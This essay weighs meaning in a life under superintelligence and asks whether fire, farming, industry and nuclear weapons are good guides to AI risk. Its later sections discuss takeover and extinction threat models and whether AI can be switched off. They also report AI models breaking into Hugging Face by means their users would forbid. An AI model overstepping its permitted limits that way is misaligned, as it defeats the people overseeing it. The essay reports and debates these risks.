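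Small pleasures are harder to use up. Bostrom says that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you had a century earlier. That seems right, but people who fear being useless aren't worried about running out of small pleasures.

For people who want difficulty and the chance of failure, Bostrom recommends games and sports. Climbers don't think climbing is pointless just because a helicopter could take them to the top. The philosopher John Danaher makes a fuller case for games in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), arguing that we should welcome the end of work and that a life of games could be a good one. He draws on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who carried the ball to the hole wouldn't be playing golf, so she loses nothing if a machine could carry it there for her. In Danaher's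 utopia, players could still develop skills, show courage and generosity, make friends and invent new games.

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you would lift in two years, there would be little reason to hold the contest. If people could redesign their bodies, the athlete with the best engineers would win. This is a serious problem for champions but a smaller one for everyone else, since thousands of people already run marathons knowing they will finish somewhere in the middle.

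Suits himself raised a deeper doubt at the end of *The Grasshopper* (1978), where his hero imagines people discovering that everything they do is a game and deciding that such lives are hardly worth living. A surgeon and a golfer may have equally steady hands, but a patient depends on the surgeon's. Danaher can reply that an activity can be good without being useful to anyone. That is true of golf, but many people would still want some of what they do to be useful.

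Bostrom therefore also considers ways to make people needed again. One person could arrange to be miserable unless another climbed Everest, so that the climb would help someone. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer calls this "a little gimmicky". The misery exists only to provide a purpose, and the miserable person could end it at any time. A more natural case is a footballer whose town will be unhappy if she misses a penalty. The townspeople didn't decide to care in order to help her, so her effort really makes a difference to them.

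Finally, some acts have to come from a particular person. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur in someone's place, and only a grandson can keep the promise he made to his grandmother. The reviewer objects that a superintelligence might work out which religion was true, and worship would then become more like an obligatory chore. That wouldn't affect the promise to the grandmother, but most people have made too few such promises to keep them occupied for a century.

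Bostrom also mentions places where people could live without the help of advanced technology. A climber who fell there would die. But a climber lying in a crevasse might change her mind and beg for help. The danger she wanted would be real only if nobody would rescue her, so the rules would have to let her die for the sake of someone's idea of authenticity. People would have to decide together whether to allow such places, and making such decisions might give some of them a purpose.

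### Engaging with what matters, and making a difference

Whether these answers are enough depends on what makes a life meaningful. The philosopher Susan Wolf, in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), argues that meaning comes from active engagement with things worth caring about. Both parts are necessary. Someone who happily spends her life copying telephone directories is engaged with something worthless, while a bored doctor does valuable work but isn't engaged in it. On this account, a cellist in a solved world could have a meaningful life. The music would be as good as it is now, and she could love it and play it well, even if a machine played it better.

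A stricter view is that a life has meaning only if it makes the world better than it would otherwise have been. Hammerton notes that the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory has a similar requirement, that people be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. If human effort were entirely redundant, nobody could meet that condition. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good things around us, which people in his utopia could do better than anyone can today. Hammerton finds this view at least plausible, but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend it against rival theories.

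If a life had meaning only by making a difference that no one else would have made, many lives would already lack meaning. When a nurse resigns, the hospital usually hires another who is about as good, so her choice to become a nurse may make little difference to her patients. Most of us still think her work is meaningful, probably because patients need nurses and she is one of the people who look after them. Superintelligence would remove even this kind of contribution, because patients would no longer need human nurses.

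Superintelligence also threatens Wolf's kind of meaning, though much less. Many projects are worth caring about only because they are useful. In an earlier essay, Wolf gives the example of a scientist whose life's work becomes useless because someone else announces the same medical breakthrough a few weeks before he would have made it. She thinks such a failure can deprive a life of meaning. With superintelligence, every medical researcher could be in his position and would know it before starting. The cellist's playing would still be meaningful, but the researcher would have to learn to love biology for its own sake.

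### Would a very long life become tedious?

The medical gain might also destroy meaning by itself. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams discusses a fictional singer, Elina Makropulos, who is 342 years old because an elixir has kept her at 42 for three centuries. Everything now bores her, and she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

Williams thinks this would eventually happen to anyone. Some desires, such as wanting to be warm, matter only if we are going to be alive anyway. Others, such as wanting to finish a book or see a daughter grow up, give us a reason to stay alive. He calls these categorical desires. Someone whose character stayed the same would eventually run out of them. If her character changed enough to give her new ones, she would have little reason now to look forward to satisfying them, because they would belong to someone too unlike her.

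The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that many pleasures are repeatable. People can keep enjoying music, good food and their friends indefinitely, as long as they take breaks from them. The second half of the argument also seems too strong, because a ten-year-old has good reason to hope that she will live to 50, even though by then she will want almost nothing that she wants now. Elina was also the only person who didn't age. If everyone had been given the treatment, she wouldn't have had to watch all her friends die.

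Williams was also arguing against endless life, while Bostrom's medical forecast is an average of 1,400 years. Anyone who found that too long could stop the treatment, as Elina did. If everyone chose to stop after another 300 years, people would live about 270 more years on average at Bostrom's death rates. The highest acceptable risk of a launch that killed everyone would then fall only from 97% to 85%. With a 3% discount rate, the acceptable risk would stay at 44%, because years that far ahead are given almost no weight.

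Tedium is a greater danger when people are also redundant. The desires that keep people going are often for things that need doing, such as bringing up a child or getting a business through a bad year. Chace, discussing *Deep Utopia*, points out that even parenting would take up too little of a very long life to give it a purpose. Twenty years of raising a child would be about 1.4% of a 1,400-year life. So the boredom that Williams expected after centuries might set in much sooner if a superintelligence took care of everything else.

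### What happens to people who don't work

Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed research on people who already live without work or don't need it. Losing a job does great harm. In a Danish study of plant closures, workers who lost their jobs had a death rate 79% higher than normal in the year of the layoff and still 11% higher 20 years later. Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives, though their day-to-day mood is often about as good as that of people with jobs, since they spend less time on work they dislike.

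Retirement looks quite different from unemployment. In one study that followed people through retirement, about 70% showed little change in wellbeing, 25% got worse and then recovered, and 5% improved. No group declined permanently, but the study included only people who survived for at least eight years or so. The 20 to 30% of retirees who feel they were forced out do badly, much as unemployed people do. Retirement also seems to speed up mental decline. On average it slightly reduces people's sense of purpose, although people who leave exhausting jobs with little freedom often gain one.

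When people who have been unemployed reach retirement age, their wellbeing can rise even if their income and daily routine stay the same. They are no longer expected to have a job, which suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from shame. That shame might disappear if nobody worked. But retirees can look back on decades of being useful, and many still look after grandchildren or volunteer. Older volunteers benefit from as little as an hour a week, but the charities they help presumably have work that needs doing.

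Lottery winners can show what people do when they no longer have to work for money. In American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89% kept working after a win. The Swedish result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the average prize was under $400,000 in today's money, too little for most people to retire on. But in one American study, the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. The economist Erik Lindqvist and his colleagues surveyed Swedish players between five and 22 years after their lotteries, and found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than those who had won little. So people can have much more money and still feel that their lives are going well. However, lottery winners can keep working because other people still need their work, so these studies don't show how people would feel if little needed doing.

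Trials of cash transfers have also found that most people keep working. In Finland, 2,000 unemployed people received €560 a month for two years without having to look for a job. They worked slightly more than the control group and rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8, though the survey's response rate was low and recipients were more likely to answer than controls. In a larger American trial, researchers gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked an hour or two less each week than people who got $50 a month, and mostly used the time for leisure. Their mental health improved at first, but the improvement had faded by the second year.

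These trials measured the effects of more money, which is only part of what superintelligence would change. The payments were too small to replace a decent wage, and everyone knew when they would end. Recipients lived among people who worked, and could return to work themselves. An income for life in a country with no jobs would be a different experience, even if the monthly amount were the same.

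### Chess players and mathematicians

People have kept playing chess long after machines surpassed them at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. Yet Chess.com had more than 100 million members by the end of 2022. Players use computers to train and to check their games, but they still want to play each other. But Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, retired three years after losing to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, partly because he could no longer feel that he was at the top of the Go world.

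Chess supports Danaher's view that games can survive superhuman machines. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of life, because nobody ever needed chess to be played well. Patients do need surgery to be done well, so hospitals would stop employing surgeons who were as far behind machines as grandmasters now are.

Mathematicians faced a closer test in 2026, because they had been producing new knowledge. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) found nobody who thought AI would replace mathematicians. Three months later, Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem, told Fortune (2026) that people could check the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

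*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an article in Understanding AI, draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at their international congress in July. Many were optimistic, at least about the next few years. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected people to supply new theories while AI worked out technical details. Jacob Tsimerman, another medallist that year, expected AI to surpass professional mathematicians very soon and was joining OpenAI's safety team.

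Mathematicians grew more pessimistic in October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts at once. Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin described his field as "annihilated", and that some young researchers now wonder whether they have a future in the subject.

Klainerman thinks they do, because mathematics is more about understanding than proof. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, using the symmetries of the solutions, and his ideas transformed algebra while Abel's proof fell into obscurity. Klainerman expects people to keep supplying ideas like Galois's. His optimism therefore depends on AI not learning to produce such ideas, which a superintelligence by definition would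 be able to do.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at Toronto, describes a source of meaning that would remain even then. He imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and guides who can explain them all. He thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and would start by asking how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. They would still have to work to understand the answer. This is meaning in Wolf's sense, and it would satisfy someone who does mathematics in order to understand it, but not someone who wants to be the first to know or to give other people something they lack.

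William Thurston's early career suggests that Litt may be too hopeful about what people would do in practice. Thurston proved important theorems about geometric structures called foliations so quickly that other mathematicians left the field, and it died. There were still open questions to work on and his proofs to study, but few people wanted to spend years following one man so far ahead of them.

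This evidence all comes from the first months of a change, and mostly from people who love their work more than most people do. Some of their distress is about jobs, credit and the risk that companies will use their unpublished ideas, which would matter less if nobody needed a career. Mathematicians are also still needed, since OpenAI's release left them hundreds of proofs to check and explain, and Duminil-Copin's field had more work than before.

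### How much meaning is a longer life worth?

If quality of life includes meaning, Bostrom's formula for the highest acceptable risk can account for a loss of meaning. Suppose superintelligence cured diseases without slowing ageing, and raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60. If their lives also became a third worse, those 60 years would be worth only 40 of the old ones. If quality of life fell further, launching superintelligence would be a mistake even if it carried no risk.

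If people gained 1,400 years, the loss of meaning would hardly affect the result without discounting. Halving the quality of life would be equivalent to living 700 years at the old quality, and the highest acceptable risk would still be 94%. But with a 3% discount rate, a fall in quality of about 44% would cancel the whole gain.

| Fall in quality of life | 60 years | 1,400 years | 1,400 years, 3% discounting |
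|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 97% | 44% |
| A tenth | 26% | 97% | 38% |
| A quarter | 11% | 96% | 26% |
| A half | No risk acceptable | 94% | No risk acceptable |

In this formula, losing 10% of life's quality for certain is as bad as a 10% risk of immediate death, so the largest loss worth accepting at zero risk always equals the largest risk worth accepting with no loss of quality. The loss of quality also has to be net of any gains. Better health, more time with friends and freedom from bad jobs would all improve life, so meaning could decline a great deal before life as a whole became 44% worse.

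Nobody knows how large the fall would be, and we can't work it out from surveys of life satisfaction. Zero on those surveys usually means the worst life someone can imagine, which most people wouldn't equate with the formula's zero, a life no better than being dead. Häggström complains that Bostrom's analysis of timing is mostly about how good people feel, not what they prefer. The formula allows any measure of quality, but someone would have to choose one that gave proper weight to being needed.

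We may not be able to multiply meaning by years at all. The formula makes 1,400 years at 3% of today's quality better than 40 years at full quality, because 1,400 × 0.03 is 42. Few people would agree. The philosopher Roger Crisp illustrates the problem with a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who died at 77, and the life of an oyster that feels mild pleasure for as long as you like. If pleasure and time are all that count, a long enough oyster life is better. Many people would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lived, which means that for them some goods can't be replaced by any quantity of lesser ones.

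Still, people move to duller jobs for the sake of their health, and most patients would give up a fulfilling career to survive cancer. They accept such losses of meaning when enough of what they care about would remain. So the formula's way of weighing meaning against years of life is probably roughly right for small losses, but a life with almost no meaning left may not be worth extending. Hammerton makes a similar complaint about *Deep Utopia*, where Bostrom suggests that intense experiences could compensate for a lack of meaning but never explains how to weigh the two.

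Meaning may also belong to a whole life rather than to each year of it. A midwife of 60 has already delivered thousands of babies, and ten idle centuries wouldn't undo that. If so, she could treat the extra years as a long, pleasant retirement. A girl born on the day superintelligence launches would never have known people to need her work. She might not mind, and if welfare depends only on how life feels, she would then be no worse off. But if achievement and usefulness are good in themselves, she would have missed something that no length of life could replace, and an older generation that had already had it would have made that choice for her.

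## What do fire and other earlier technologies show?

Earlier generations have made choices of this kind. The first people to keep a fire burning committed their descendants to living with fire, and almost nobody now wishes they hadn't. Some defenders of rapid AI development use this example to argue that fear shouldn't stop us from building AI. Fire burned people and their homes, and its first users could not have foreseen pottery, steel or steam engines. If early humans had given up fire because it burned people, the argument goes, all of us would be far worse off, and our fear of AI may one day look just as short-sighted.

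### Who compared AI with fire

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made the best-known comparison at a public interview in San Francisco in January 2018. Gizmodo quoted him as saying AI is "more profound than, I dunno, electricity or fire". A text reposted on Tencent Cloud includes the warning that followed, which the short quotation leaves out. The interviewer, Kara Swisher, objected that fire was pretty good, and Pichai answered that it "kills people, too". He said people had learned to harness fire but had to overcome its downsides, and that we should be concerned about AI as well. Android Authority's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire* (2018) took him to mean that AI was useful but dangerous. He repeated the comparison at Davos a few days later and again in 2020, and Fortune (2023) reported it after he appeared on CBS's *60 Minutes*.

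Big Think's introduction to its interview with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel links him to the same comparison with fire, but he doesn't mention fire in the interview itself. His examples are farming and language, whose inventors could not have foreseen space flight or differential calculus. He thinks people have always done "amazing new things that we didn't fully understand" and will keep doing so. He also says that language or civilisation could have led to everyone's death, and that superhuman AI "could kill everyone".

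Neither man offers the past as proof that AI is safe. Adam Thierer, who wrote a book in favour of innovation without prior permission, comes closer to doing so. In Townhall's *Free AI* (2026), he says history shows that "technology has been a friend of humanity" and that AI will be one too, if we allow it.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly gives a reason why new tools might generally do more good than harm. Michael Shermer, writing in Skeptic, quotes his example of the first stone hammer, which someone could use to kill a neighbour or to build a shelter. Kelly says that having the choice is itself a small good, so each new tool tips the balance slightly towards benefit even if its good and harmful uses cancel out. But a murdered neighbour has no further choices, and the argument works only if people are still there to make them.

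### What we know about fire

Archaeologists struggle to date the first human use of fire because lightning also burns things. The oldest candidates are Kenyan sites from about 1.5 million years ago. Gowlett (2016), in *The discovery of fire by humans*, describes burned sediment at one and lumps of baked clay at another, but says it is hard to rule out that a nearby natural fire baked the clay. The evidence is better at Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, where people left ash, burnt plants and bone about a million years ago. Cuddihy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Burn Selection*, point out that a natural fire is unlikely inside a cave. Even so, Stepka, Azuri and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)*, count only a handful of sites worldwide that link early humans with fire more than 500,000 years ago.

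Keeping a fire going is easier than making one. In December 2025 a team led by the British Museum reported the oldest known evidence of deliberate fire-making, from more than 400,000 years ago, at Barnham in Suffolk. University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025) lists a patch of heated clay, flint handaxes shattered by heat and two small pieces of iron pyrite, which makes sparks when struck with flint. According to Davis, in *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England*, pyrite doesn't occur naturally there, so somebody probably brought it. The fire-makers were probably early Neanderthals, although the team has found no human bones at the site.

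Researchers had been arguing about whether Neanderthals could make fire or only gathered it from wildfires. The pyrite found at Barnham matters to that debate, though there are only two fragments of it. Metcalfe (2025), in *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making*, quotes Nick Ashton, the Barnham study's senior author, as saying that more than 36 years of work in the area had never turned up pyrite before. *Use it or lose it* criticises an earlier study of French handaxes, which inferred fire-making from wear marks but found no pyrite on the tools.

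In *Catching Fire* (2009), the primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that fire made us human because our ancestors began cooking nearly two million years ago, around the time *Homo erectus* appeared. Cooked food is softer and gives the body more energy, so people who ate it could manage with smaller teeth and shorter guts. Guts use a lot of energy, so shorter ones could have left more for a bigger brain. Experiments support the claim that cooked food gives more energy, since mice keep their weight up better on cooked meat and sweet potatoes than on the same foods raw.

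The main objection is that Wrangham's cooks lived at least 800,000 years before the fires at Wonderwerk. He can reply that campfires rarely leave traces that last so long, but that doesn't show that earlier fires existed. Other changes could also explain the smaller teeth. In 2016 Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman estimated that early humans would have needed to chew about 17% less if meat made up a third of their diet and they used stone tools to slice it and to pound their roots. Cuddihy and colleagues think fire gave people an enormous survival advantage, but they can't be sure that it alone drove these changes in the body.

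Whatever first made people depend on fire, they can no longer live as their ancestors did before it, even if they want to. In a German survey of more than 500 people on raw-food diets, about 30% of the women under 45 had partly or completely stopped menstruating. These women could buy food from all over the world, and a forager without fire would have done worse.

Fire still kills on a large scale. Cuddihy and colleagues cite more than 180,000 deaths from burns in 2004. Smoke kills far more people. The World Health Organization estimates that household air pollution, mostly smoke from cooking on open fires and simple stoves, killed around 3 million people a year in the early 2020s. Together, burns and indoor smoke account for roughly one death in 20 worldwide. A family that cooks on wood would still be worse off with no fire at all, but electric cookers came hundreds of thousands of years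 after people began using fire, and many families can't afford one.

People may also have evolved to survive burns better. Cuddihy and colleagues examined 94 genes that respond to burns and found signs of unusually fast evolution in the human line in at least nine. That is 9.5%, compared with the 2 to 5% that earlier studies found across the genome. Many of these genes also help fight infection, which often drives fast evolution, so burns may not be the cause. If they are, people came to tolerate burns partly because, over many generations, those who healed badly died or left fewer children.

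### Farming, factories and the bomb

Fire is an easy case because it helped its first users immediately. Farming took longer to benefit people. When people in the Middle East began to farm, over 11,000 years ago, the world probably had about 5 million inhabitants. By 2,000 years ago it had 200 to 300 million. Yet the farmers' skeletons suggest that many of them were less healthy than the foragers before them. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to those predictions, early farmers were about 3.8 cm shorter than earlier people, and the difference shrank only gradually through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, researchers estimated that life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19 as people came to rely on maize.

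Skeletons can give a false picture of a population's health. A disease usually has to last for months to mark bone, so people with damaged bones may be those who survived it longest. A growing population also buries more children because it has more of them, which lowers the average age in its cemetery even if everyone is as healthy as before. This effect of population growth makes the Illinois figures doubtful, but it does little to explain why the European farmers were short. Early farmers probably had worse health, though nobody can say exactly how much worse.

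Early farmers had reasons to continue farming. Land could feed more children when farmed than when used for hunting, and within a few generations there were too many people to go back. Someone who counts possible people might call farming a great success from the start, because it allowed many more people to live. On a person-affecting view, the benefits to us do nothing to make up for the bad teeth of a farmer who lived 9,000 years ago.

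Britain's Industrial Revolution is better documented. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Most of the gain went to the owners of capital. Allen called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%. Historians dispute the size of the earlier gap because they disagree about what workers paid for food and rent, and some think wages began rising earlier. Wage figures also don't reflect how unhealthy the new cities were. A baby born in Liverpool in 1841 could expect to live about 26 years, compared with 45 in Surrey.

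Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, says that every technological revolution has created more jobs than it destroyed, "on a lag". But the pause lasted sixty years, so someone who started work at 20 in 1780 would have been 80 when it ended. Messer also notes that American unemployment was only about 4.5% in August 2026, so AI hasn't yet caused mass joblessness. Low unemployment wouldn't tell us whether a new pause had begun, because the workers Engels described mostly had jobs but were badly paid.

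Nuclear technology differs from the others because its inventors foresaw both its benefits and its dangers. In 1939 Leo Szilard wrote, and Albert Einstein signed, a letter to President Roosevelt that promised a new source of energy and warned of "extremely powerful bombs". Both came within about 15 years. Reactors now supply about 9% of the world's electricity, and doctors use radioactive materials in more than 40 million procedures a year. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971 by replacing coal and gas.

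The bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Nine countries now have about 12,000 warheads. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Even if the chance of such a war is only 0.1% a year, that is an average of 5 million deaths a year, more than reactors prevented in four decades. But fear of these weapons may have prevented another world war. The last one killed at least 70 million people, and a war that size every 25 years would kill an average of about 3 million a year. After 80 years, we still don't know whether nuclear technology has been good for humanity overall.

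### Five ways to compare them

| | Fire | Farming | British industry | Nuclear technology | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst accident | A city burns | Famine kills millions | Thousands die in a chemical leak; the climate warms | Thousands die after a reactor accident; billions in a war | Everyone dies |
| Chance to learn from mistakes | After every fire | After every harvest | After every accident | After reactor accidents, but perhaps not after a war | From weaker systems, but perhaps not after a launch |
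| Speed of spread | Hundreds of thousands of years | About 1 km a year across Europe | About a century | Four years from the first American bomb to the first Soviet one | Possibly days, because people or AIs can copy software |
| Reversibility | Easy at first, then impossible without huge loss of life | The same | The same | States can scrap bombs but not the knowledge | Only while people can switch it off |
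| Aims of its own | No | No | No | No | Possibly |

People made most earlier technologies safe by learning from accidents. In aviation, for example, about one in every 350,000 people boarding an airliner around 1970 died in an accident, compared with about one in 14 million around 2020. Investigators achieved this by studying crashes that killed thousands of people and changing aircraft and procedures after each one. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* lists aviation, railways and nuclear energy among the technologies that people have managed with clear standards and sensible regulation. These examples support regulating AI in the same way if investigators can survive its failures and learn from them, but they are less reassuring about a system whose first serious failure could kill the investigators too.

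Speed matters for the same reason. When farmers advanced across Europe at about a kilometre a year, people further west had centuries to see the effects, though few of them knew it was happening. TheWrap quotes Alexandr Wang's prediction that AI could accelerate nearly every field "beyond what humans can understand or monitor". If he is right, regulators would still be studying one version of an AI when companies, or the AI itself, replaced it.

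SE Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, argues that switching AI off is easy. Today's systems need electricity, hardware and constant maintenance from people, so an AI that displeases them "just gets turned off". That is a good reason not to prepare for an imminent conflict with AI. Gyges accepts that an AI able to obtain its own power, parts and guarded buildings would be more worrying, but believes we are nowhere close to one. The disagreement is over whether anyone will build such a system, and whether people would still want to turn it off once they depended on it. People's dependence on fire suggests they would not. The ability to reverse a choice is most valuable before such a system is built and before people come to depend on it.

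### The gambles that failed

If 1,000 intelligent species on separate planets each took five technological gambles, and each gamble carried a 20% chance of extinction, about 330 species would survive all five. Historians of each surviving species could correctly report that new technology had never destroyed it, but its next gamble would still carry a 20% risk. Judging the risk only from the species that survived would be survivorship bias.

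The bias affects only gambles that could have killed everyone. If farming had gone badly in one valley, people elsewhere would have survived to notice. The good records of fire, farming and factories are therefore fairly trustworthy, but none of these could have ended humanity all at once, so we can infer little from them about a technology that might. Nuclear war is a closer match, but the fact that we have avoided it is weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of all-out war had been 1% in each of the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, we would still have had a 46% chance of avoiding it. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. He was right, but we can't tell from the absence of nuclear war whether his judgment was reliable or very lucky.

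If technologies often carried a serious risk of killing everyone, some of them should have killed a tenth or a half of humanity by now, leaving enough survivors to record it. None has, and even the Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive. This is decent evidence that the average past technology was unlikely to cause extinction, but it doesn't show whether superintelligence would be average.

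In 1955, John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, took comfort from humanity having survived similar trials before. He wrote that it appears to have "a congenital ability to come through", though never without some trouble (quoted in Nielsen, 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*). But people can only look back on such a record if humanity has survived, which limits what the record shows about future risks. Von Neumann also recognized that the next test might be different, because people had absorbed earlier technological change by spreading into new areas, and its effects now reached the whole Earth.

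### One bad draw

Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have drawn many white and grey balls but so far no black one. We can't put a ball back, because people can't decide to forget a discovery. Bostrom hypothesises that there is some level of technology at which a civilisation will almost certainly be devastated, unless it becomes much better at stopping dangerous individuals and getting governments to cooperate.

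Nielsen uses nuclear weapons to show how luck might matter. To make a bomb, a country needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Physicists didn't know that before they did the research. If it had turned out that anyone could destroy a city with sand and a microwave oven, cities might not have lasted long. Nielsen calls such discoveries "recipes for ruin", meaning instructions that are cheap and simple to follow and would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He thinks people will probably find one eventually under our present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner.

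It is hard to rule such a thing out by intuition. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, called the atomic bomb project "the biggest fool thing we have ever done" and was sure the bomb would never go off. The idea that two inert lumps of metal could flatten a city does sound absurd until you know the physics. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, says many physicists would agree that discovering the atomic bomb is "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis. If AI can now help with the Riemann hypothesis, it might find a recipe that people have missed. But cleverness alone would not have produced the uranium for the bomb, and the Manhattan Project needed more than 100,000 workers as well as physicists.

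Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn shows that no number of good inventions proves the next one safe. It doesn't show that we should stop inventing, because some inventions, such as vaccines, protect us from other dangers. The order of inventions also matters, since a missile shield invented before long-range missiles would have made them much less frightening. Bostrom's remedies are dangerous too. A world government that could watch everyone closely enough to stop someone making a bomb with a microwave could also watch its opponents. Superintelligence would differ from earlier inventions because it could invent things itself. If Amodei's forecast of a century of medical progress in ten years came true in every science, people would face a hundred years of inventions in ten, with a tenth of the time to deal with each.

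### Has every generation thought itself the exception?

Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists nine technologies that alarmed people, from writing to social media. Socrates feared that writing would ruin people's memories, and in the 1890s doctors warned that cycling would give women a disfigured "bicycle face". According to the article, each fear now looks somewhere between moderately and completely unhinged, and AI is unlikely to be the exception. These past false alarms are a good reason to distrust our alarm about AI, because alarm feels the same whether or not it is justified.

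Nine past technologies are too small a sample to offer much reassurance about superintelligence. Suppose each had the same independent chance of killing everyone as superintelligence does. Surviving all nine would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 28% per technology. Surviving 100 would lower that limit to about 3%, but a 3% risk to 8 billion people is still 240 million expected deaths. It is also hard to believe that the bicycle, whose critics worried about its effect on riders' faces, belongs in the same risk category as superintelligence.

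The list also includes only fears that look silly now and leaves out warnings that proved right. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, after it had killed workers at the refineries that made it, but the last country to sell it for cars did not stop until 2021. Chemists warned correctly in 1974 that gases used in fridges and spray cans could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out. The article's example of cash machines is also less reassuring now. They did not replace American bank tellers for decades, as it says, but the number of tellers has fallen by more than a third since 2010.

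Messer makes a different version of the complaint. He says the people who predicted mass unemployment until about 2023 switched to predicting extinction when the jobs didn't disappear, and that they need AI to be dangerous because it makes them important. Some people may have done this. But Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines in the 1960s, Michie polled his colleagues about a takeover in the early 1970s, and Müller and Bostrom ran their survey a decade before the supposed switch. Messer also co-founded an AI company, so dismissing everyone with something to sell would mean dismissing him too.

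The development of nuclear weapons also raised the fear that a technology might kill everyone. During the Manhattan Project, physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated how fast the burning air would lose energy and correctly concluded that the fire would go out. Nobody has a comparable equation for what a superintelligence would do, which is why estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to well over half.

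### Tools and rivals

Mekelberg writes that technology is morally neutral and that people determine whether it does good or harm. That is a fair description of uranium. A fire can spread where nobody wanted it, but it doesn't notice people's efforts to put it out or plan ways to stop them. Every technology in the table except superintelligence is a tool in this sense, so their records don't show how people would fare against something that plans.

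The relationship between humans and less intelligent species may be a better comparison for superintelligence. Skeptic quotes the film-maker James Barrat, who asks whether we consult field mice before ploughing up their homes. We don't hate mice, but we want the field. Neanderthals are a closer example. They probably made the fires at Barnham, so they had mastered the technology that is supposed to reassure us, but they still died out about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of our own species spreading across Europe. Researchers disagree about how far we were to blame. Neanderthals also lived in small groups and changing climates, and some had children with the newcomers, so most people alive today carry a little of their DNA.

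The comparison with other species doesn't always point to extinction. The world has at most a few hundred thousand wolves and at least 700 million dogs. Dogs did well because people liked having them around, though people also decide what they eat, whether they breed and when they die. Most mice are fine too, because people rarely want anything they have. People are also designing AI and can try to give it aims they like, which no other species could do with humans.

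Shermer thinks the whole analogy is mistaken. Evolution gave animals fear, anger and a taste for dominance because these helped them reproduce, and AI has no such history. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that pessimists project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Like Agar, he expects enough warning for people to reprogram an AI that developed a bad motive. He is right about evolution, but an AI can pursue an aim without feelings or a drive to dominate, as a chess program pursues checkmate. After AI models broke into Hugging Face in July, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #178*, argued that the models "just want to complete tasks", even by means they know their users would forbid.

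### Does intelligence help a species survive?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that humans have existed long enough to know whether intelligence is good for us, though many people assume it must be because it made us dominant. Our species is about 300,000 years old, while horseshoe crabs have lasted for 450 million years with hardly any brain. The survivors of mass extinctions tended to be small animals that could eat many things or shelter underground, and researchers don't list intelligence among the traits that helped. A trait can also help an individual while making the species more fragile. Larger-brained birds die less often, but larger-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction, partly because they have fewer young and raise them more slowly.

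Klotz's main argument, which he calls the existential risk paradox, is that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that leads a species to threaten its own existence. People took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. He thinks even an aligned superintelligence would pose this risk, because it would still give us the power to change the world faster than we can predict the results. Nielsen agrees that obedience isn't enough, since a superintelligence that obeyed a doomsday cult could do enormous damage.

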